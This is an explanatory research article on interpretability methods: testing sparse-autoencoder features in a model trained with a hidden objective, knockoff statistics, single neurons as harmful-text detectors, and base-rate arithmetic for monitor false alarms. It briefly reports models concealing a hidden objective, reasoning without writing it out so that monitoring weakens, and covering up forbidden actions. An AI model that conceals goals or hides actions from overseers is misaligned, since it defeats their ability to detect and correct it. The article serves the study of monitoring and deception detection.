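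The third control repeated the analysis on the original Llama model, which had no hidden objective. These are the differences in mean activation between concealing and confessing answers:

| Feature | Model with the hidden objective | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 (did not pass the correction) | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

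The original model had nothing to conceal, so its differences must come from the text of the answers. The strongest examples of two features support this. Feature 6725 was often active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and feature 53054 on answers that praise the question and then avoid it. Both models read answers from the dataset instead of writing their own, so the experiment didn't observe a model concealing anything.

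Feature 33404 is the most promising of the four because the difference appears only after training. A further test would be to measure its activity on evasive answers from a model with nothing to hide. If it were just as active on those answers, it would be a feature for evasive language rather than deception.

### Knockoffs

The Bonferroni correction tests each feature separately, so it can select many features that carry the same information. With many features, it is also so strict that it can miss real effects. *Model-X knockoffs*, which Emmanuel Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, deal with both problems by comparing every feature with an artificial counterpart.

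The researcher first generates a copy, or knockoff, of each feature without using the labels "lie" and "honest". The copies must have the same statistical relationships as the originals, so that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. The researcher then trains one model to predict the labels from the features and copies together, and computes for each feature

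W = importance of the feature − importance of its copy

If a feature adds no information about the labels beyond what the other features provide, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive values are due to chance. For a cutoff t, the estimated share of false discoveries is

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t)

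If 40 features have a W of at least t and 3 have a W of −t or below, the estimated share of false discoveries is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%. The researcher chooses the smallest t for which this estimate is at or below the desired level and keeps the features with a W of at least t. On average, the share of false discoveries among them is then no higher than that level.

The method requires a good model of how all the features vary together, which is hard to obtain for tens of thousands of features that are usually zero. It can also miss features that have split from a broader one, because each may add little beyond the others. At a level of 10%, it selects either at least ten features or none.

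Knockoffs don't protect against a poor comparison between lies and honest answers. If stock phrases are more common in the concealing answers, a feature for stock phrases can count as a correct discovery, because it helps predict the labels. Measuring how well the selected features work still requires new data.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now focuses more on work that is likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

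One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Recent incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, have also made it more important to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

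This makes accurate labels more important and harder to check. In the database episode, researchers could compare the features for avoiding suspicion with the model's written plan for the confidence interval. When a model doesn't write down such a plan, they have to rely much more on earlier tests of those features' precision and sensitivity.

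## Single neurons used to detect harmful text

A language model's own neurons are the easiest units to try as detectors, because they need neither a trained dictionary nor labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how well neurons in models with public weights detect harmful text. The study appeared in November on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which publishes research notes and early findings.

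These neurons sit in the model's MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron), which process one token at a time. A list of numbers called the residual stream carries the model's representation of the token from layer to layer. Each neuron reads this list, computes a single number, its activation, and adds

activation × w

back to the list. Training fixes w, the neuron's output vector, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The neuron can add more or less of w, or subtract it, but it can't add anything else. A detector uses only the activation and ignores w.

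### Choosing neurons without labels

Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the model's output. To find what activates a neuron, they used the passages that activate it most strongly and an automatically written description. To find what it contributes to the output, they used a readout of w from a tool called the J-lens.

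An agent looking for a threat detector, for example, might look for a neuron that activates most strongly on threatening letters and whose output vector favours violent words. That neuron would be a reasonable candidate, but its weaker activations, like those of sparse autoencoder features, might be on other kinds of text, such as boxing reports. A high threshold would exclude the boxing reports but would probably also miss milder threats.

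The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search. Keyword search flags every text that contains a word from a list, so it flags both a threat to kill someone and advice on how to kill a frozen computer program. Similarity search usually turns texts into lists of numbers and flags texts whose numbers are close to those of a description of the harm. It can catch paraphrases, but it also catches harmless texts on the same topic. Earlier layers have already adjusted a neuron's input for context, so it isn't surprising that a neuron can outperform a word list.

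Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than the neurons. One likely reason is that a classifier can combine many units. Suppose a neuron's activation follows a normal distribution and is on average one standard deviation higher on harmful texts. If half the texts in a test set are harmful, the best threshold classifies 69% of the set correctly. Averaging 16 such neurons with independent noise would raise this to 98%. Real neurons share some of their noise, so the gain would be smaller. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues use probes to find neurons related to safety, then combine neurons from many layers into one harm detector.

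A single neuron is therefore most attractive when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has labelled examples yet. Its threshold can be set using ordinary traffic. If nearly all of that traffic is harmless, a threshold that 0.1% of the texts exceed gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Measuring how many harmful texts exceed the threshold still requires examples of harm.

### Two concepts at once

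Researchers moved away from neurons partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), the companion post on theory, Shone and Dunlap answer this objection by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds. They report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

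The main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It contributes "John" for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only these inputs would call the neuron polysemantic. The automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

The words "at once" limit the claim. If w were a mixture of a direction for "John" and a direction for "volcano", every activation would contribute both, and this is the case that Shone and Dunlap found to be rare. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions, because its activation can be positive or negative. In Llama models the activation is a product,

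activation = SiLU(gate) × up

where the gate and up values are two different weighted sums of the residual stream. The SiLU function leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. When the gate is open, the sign of the up value decides whether the neuron adds w or subtracts it, and the words that w favours need have nothing to do with the words that −w favours. The John neuron contributes "John" by subtracting w. Anyone who uses neurons as detectors should therefore treat the two signs as separate units.

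The 1% figure also depends on what counts as one concept. "John" is one concept if we count words, but two if we count what words refer to, because it can mean the tool or the evangelist. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem, and therefore groups a neuron's activations mainly by the computation they take part in. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open Alibaba model it studied, most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the others.

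This supports the companion post with a different model and method. It is less independent of Cammarata's argument that neurons are already interpretable, because he is a co-author.

### Selectivity for inputs and selectivity of effects

A response matrix has stimuli as its columns, so it shows only a neuron's selectivity for inputs. To measure the selectivity of its effects, we need a second matrix, with one row for each neuron and one column for each token the model could write next. If we ignore later layers and rescaling, each entry is the dot product of w with the direction the model uses to score that token. This is how much the token's score changes per unit of activation. A neuron has selective effects if a few entries in its row are much larger than the rest.

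The gate and up weights determine when a neuron is active, and w determines what it adds, so a neuron can have one kind of selectivity without the other. Training may align the two, but the architecture doesn't require it.

The John neuron has a selective effect but is active on texts about unrelated subjects. Another neuron could have the reverse pattern, being active only on French legal documents but slightly raising the scores of thousands of French words. It would detect French legal documents well but would be a poor tool for making the model write any particular word.

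A detector of harmful text must respond selectively to harmful inputs. A neuron that pushes the model towards refusing a request has a clear effect related to safety, but it might be active when a user asks for tomorrow's lottery numbers as well as when a user asks for a nerve agent. Even if no neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once, many harmless texts could still activate a neuron whose only effect is related to harm. Information about w can help to find neurons that a description misses, as it would for the John neuron, but measuring a neuron's precision requires its responses to new texts.

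### Sparse circuits

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. "Sparse" here means that a small number of units is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour, not that each unit is rarely active.

The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much every neuron contributes to the preference. They kept the neurons with the highest estimates, set all the others to their average activations, and checked on 40 new pairs whether the preference survived. They also tried setting only the chosen neurons to their averages, which should remove the preference. With about 200 of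 the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, both interventions gave nearly perfect results.

Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the layer's summed output, which mixes the contributions of 14,336 neurons into 4,096 numbers. Circuits built from the activations of individual neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from that output.

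The rest of the gap depended on how the researchers estimated each unit's contribution. One common method, integrated gradients, varies a unit's activation in small steps and averages the estimated effect on the output. With this method, circuits made of neurons were still somewhat larger than those made of autoencoder features. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues used RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations to calculate the estimates. A better method might find a smaller circuit of either neurons or features, so a circuit's size is only an upper limit on how many units the behaviour needs.

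They also traced how a chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron's automated description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". They could make the model name the state instead of the capital in most of 50 examples by changing this neuron's strength to between zero and twice its normal value. This experiment tested the neuron's effect on the answer, which its description of the inputs doesn't cover. All 50 questions had the same form, so the experiment doesn't show how selective that effect is on other kinds of text.

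Tigges and colleagues use "sparse" in another way, to mean that only a few neurons matter for any one token. The Qwen model sends each token to a few of its many blocks, called experts. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. The largest model is therefore sparser if we count shares and less sparse if we count neurons.

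Neither result means that a typical neuron is a good detector of rare events. If a model needs an average of 21.5% of its neurons on each token, then each neuron is needed on an average of 21.5% of tokens, because both figures are the same average over all pairs of neurons and tokens. If one token in 10,000 belongs to a harmful text, a neuron active that often can have a precision of at most 0.05%. A useful detector needs a much more selective neuron than the average or a much higher threshold.

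### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a researcher tests a neuron on 3,000 harmless texts and gets no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is q, the chance of this result is

(1 − q)^3000

which is 5% when q is 0.1%. Any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound. In general, no false alarms in n texts gives an upper bound of about 3/n.

Harmful texts may be so rare that most alarms are false even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Suppose one text in 10,000 is harmful and the neuron detects 95% of harmful texts. In a million texts, the neuron then catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raises about 1,000 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the about 1,095 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

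The same neuron looks almost perfect on a test set of 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless texts. It flags 2,850 of the harmful texts and about three of the harmless ones, so its precision is 99.9%. If its activations were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a random harmful text would activate it more strongly than a random harmless one 99.96% of the time.

The relation is easiest to see in odds:

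odds that an alarm is correct = (sensitivity / false-alarm rate) × (harmful texts / harmless texts)

The first factor is 950 in both cases. The second is 1 in the test set and about 1/10,000 in the traffic.

| Share of texts that are harmful | Correct alarms, false-alarm rate 0.1% | Correct alarms, false-alarm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 90% |
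| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 9% |

The 9% is pessimistic because it assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the highest that the clean test allows at this level of confidence. If the true rate were 0.001%, about 90% of alarms would be correct. A neuron with that rate would almost always produce no false alarms on 3,000 harmless texts, so a clean result can't be used to distinguish it from a neuron with a rate of 0.1%.

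Whether it is good enough that 9% of flagged texts are harmful depends on how the flags are used. The neuron would be a very useful first filter for a reviewer, who would read between eleven and twelve texts to find each harmful one, instead of 10,000 without it. It would be a very poor basis for blocking users automatically, because most of the texts it flags are harmless.

The same arithmetic applies to descriptions of neurons. Tigges and colleagues report that a language model given a neuron's description can predict whether the neuron is active in a passage with 95% accuracy, measured against random text. Suppose the model is wrong for 5% of the passages that activate the neuron and 5% of those that don't. If one passage in a thousand activates the neuron, fewer than 2% of the passages the model predicts will activate it actually do.

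### Testing on realistic traffic

To show that at least half of the alarms are correct when one text in 10,000 is harmful, a test needs about 31,500 harmless texts with no false alarms, or about 50,000 with one. To show that 90% are correct, it needs about 284,000 with none. These figures assume a sensitivity of 95%, but an error in the sensitivity affects precision much less than an error in the false-alarm rate does. If the sensitivity were 89% instead, a precision of 9% would fall only to 8%.

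To measure precision with less labeling, researchers can run the detector on real traffic and check only a random sample of the texts it flags. Sensitivity is much harder to measure this way, because the five harmful texts that the neuron missed are among nearly 999,000 that it didn't flag. Researchers can insert known harmful texts to estimate sensitivity, but these may be easier to detect than the ones real users write.

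The harmless texts must include some that discuss harm without causing it, such as a news report about a bombing, a nurse's question about a lethal dose or a scene from a crime novel. A neuron that responds to the topic of violence would be active on all three. Similarly, a feature for descriptions of deception might be active on a novel about a liar.

Suppose near misses make up 1% of harmless traffic, and the neuron is active on 10% of them and on no other harmless text. Its overall false-alarm rate is then 0.1%. Testers who take their harmless texts from cookery websites will see no false alarms, even with a million texts. If they collect 300 near misses instead, they should see about 30. They can then multiply the 10% rate by the share of near misses in real traffic to estimate how much near misses add to the overall rate. Ordinary texts still need a separate, larger sample, because they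 are 99% of harmless traffic and even a tiny false-alarm rate among them would matter.

The texts should also be as long as those in real use, since longer texts tend to trigger more alarms.

Researchers should fix the threshold before they see the test results. Any unit, even one that is active at random, has no false alarms if the threshold is set just above its highest activation on the harmless test texts.

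Researchers must also choose the neuron before measuring its false-alarm rate, to avoid circular selection. Suppose someone tries 1,000 neurons, each with a true false-alarm rate of 0.2%, on the same 3,000 harmless texts. Two or three of them will probably have no false alarms by luck, and the 3/n bound would wrongly put their rate at 0.1% or less. On a second set of 3,000 harmless texts, each of these neurons would raise about six false alarms on average.
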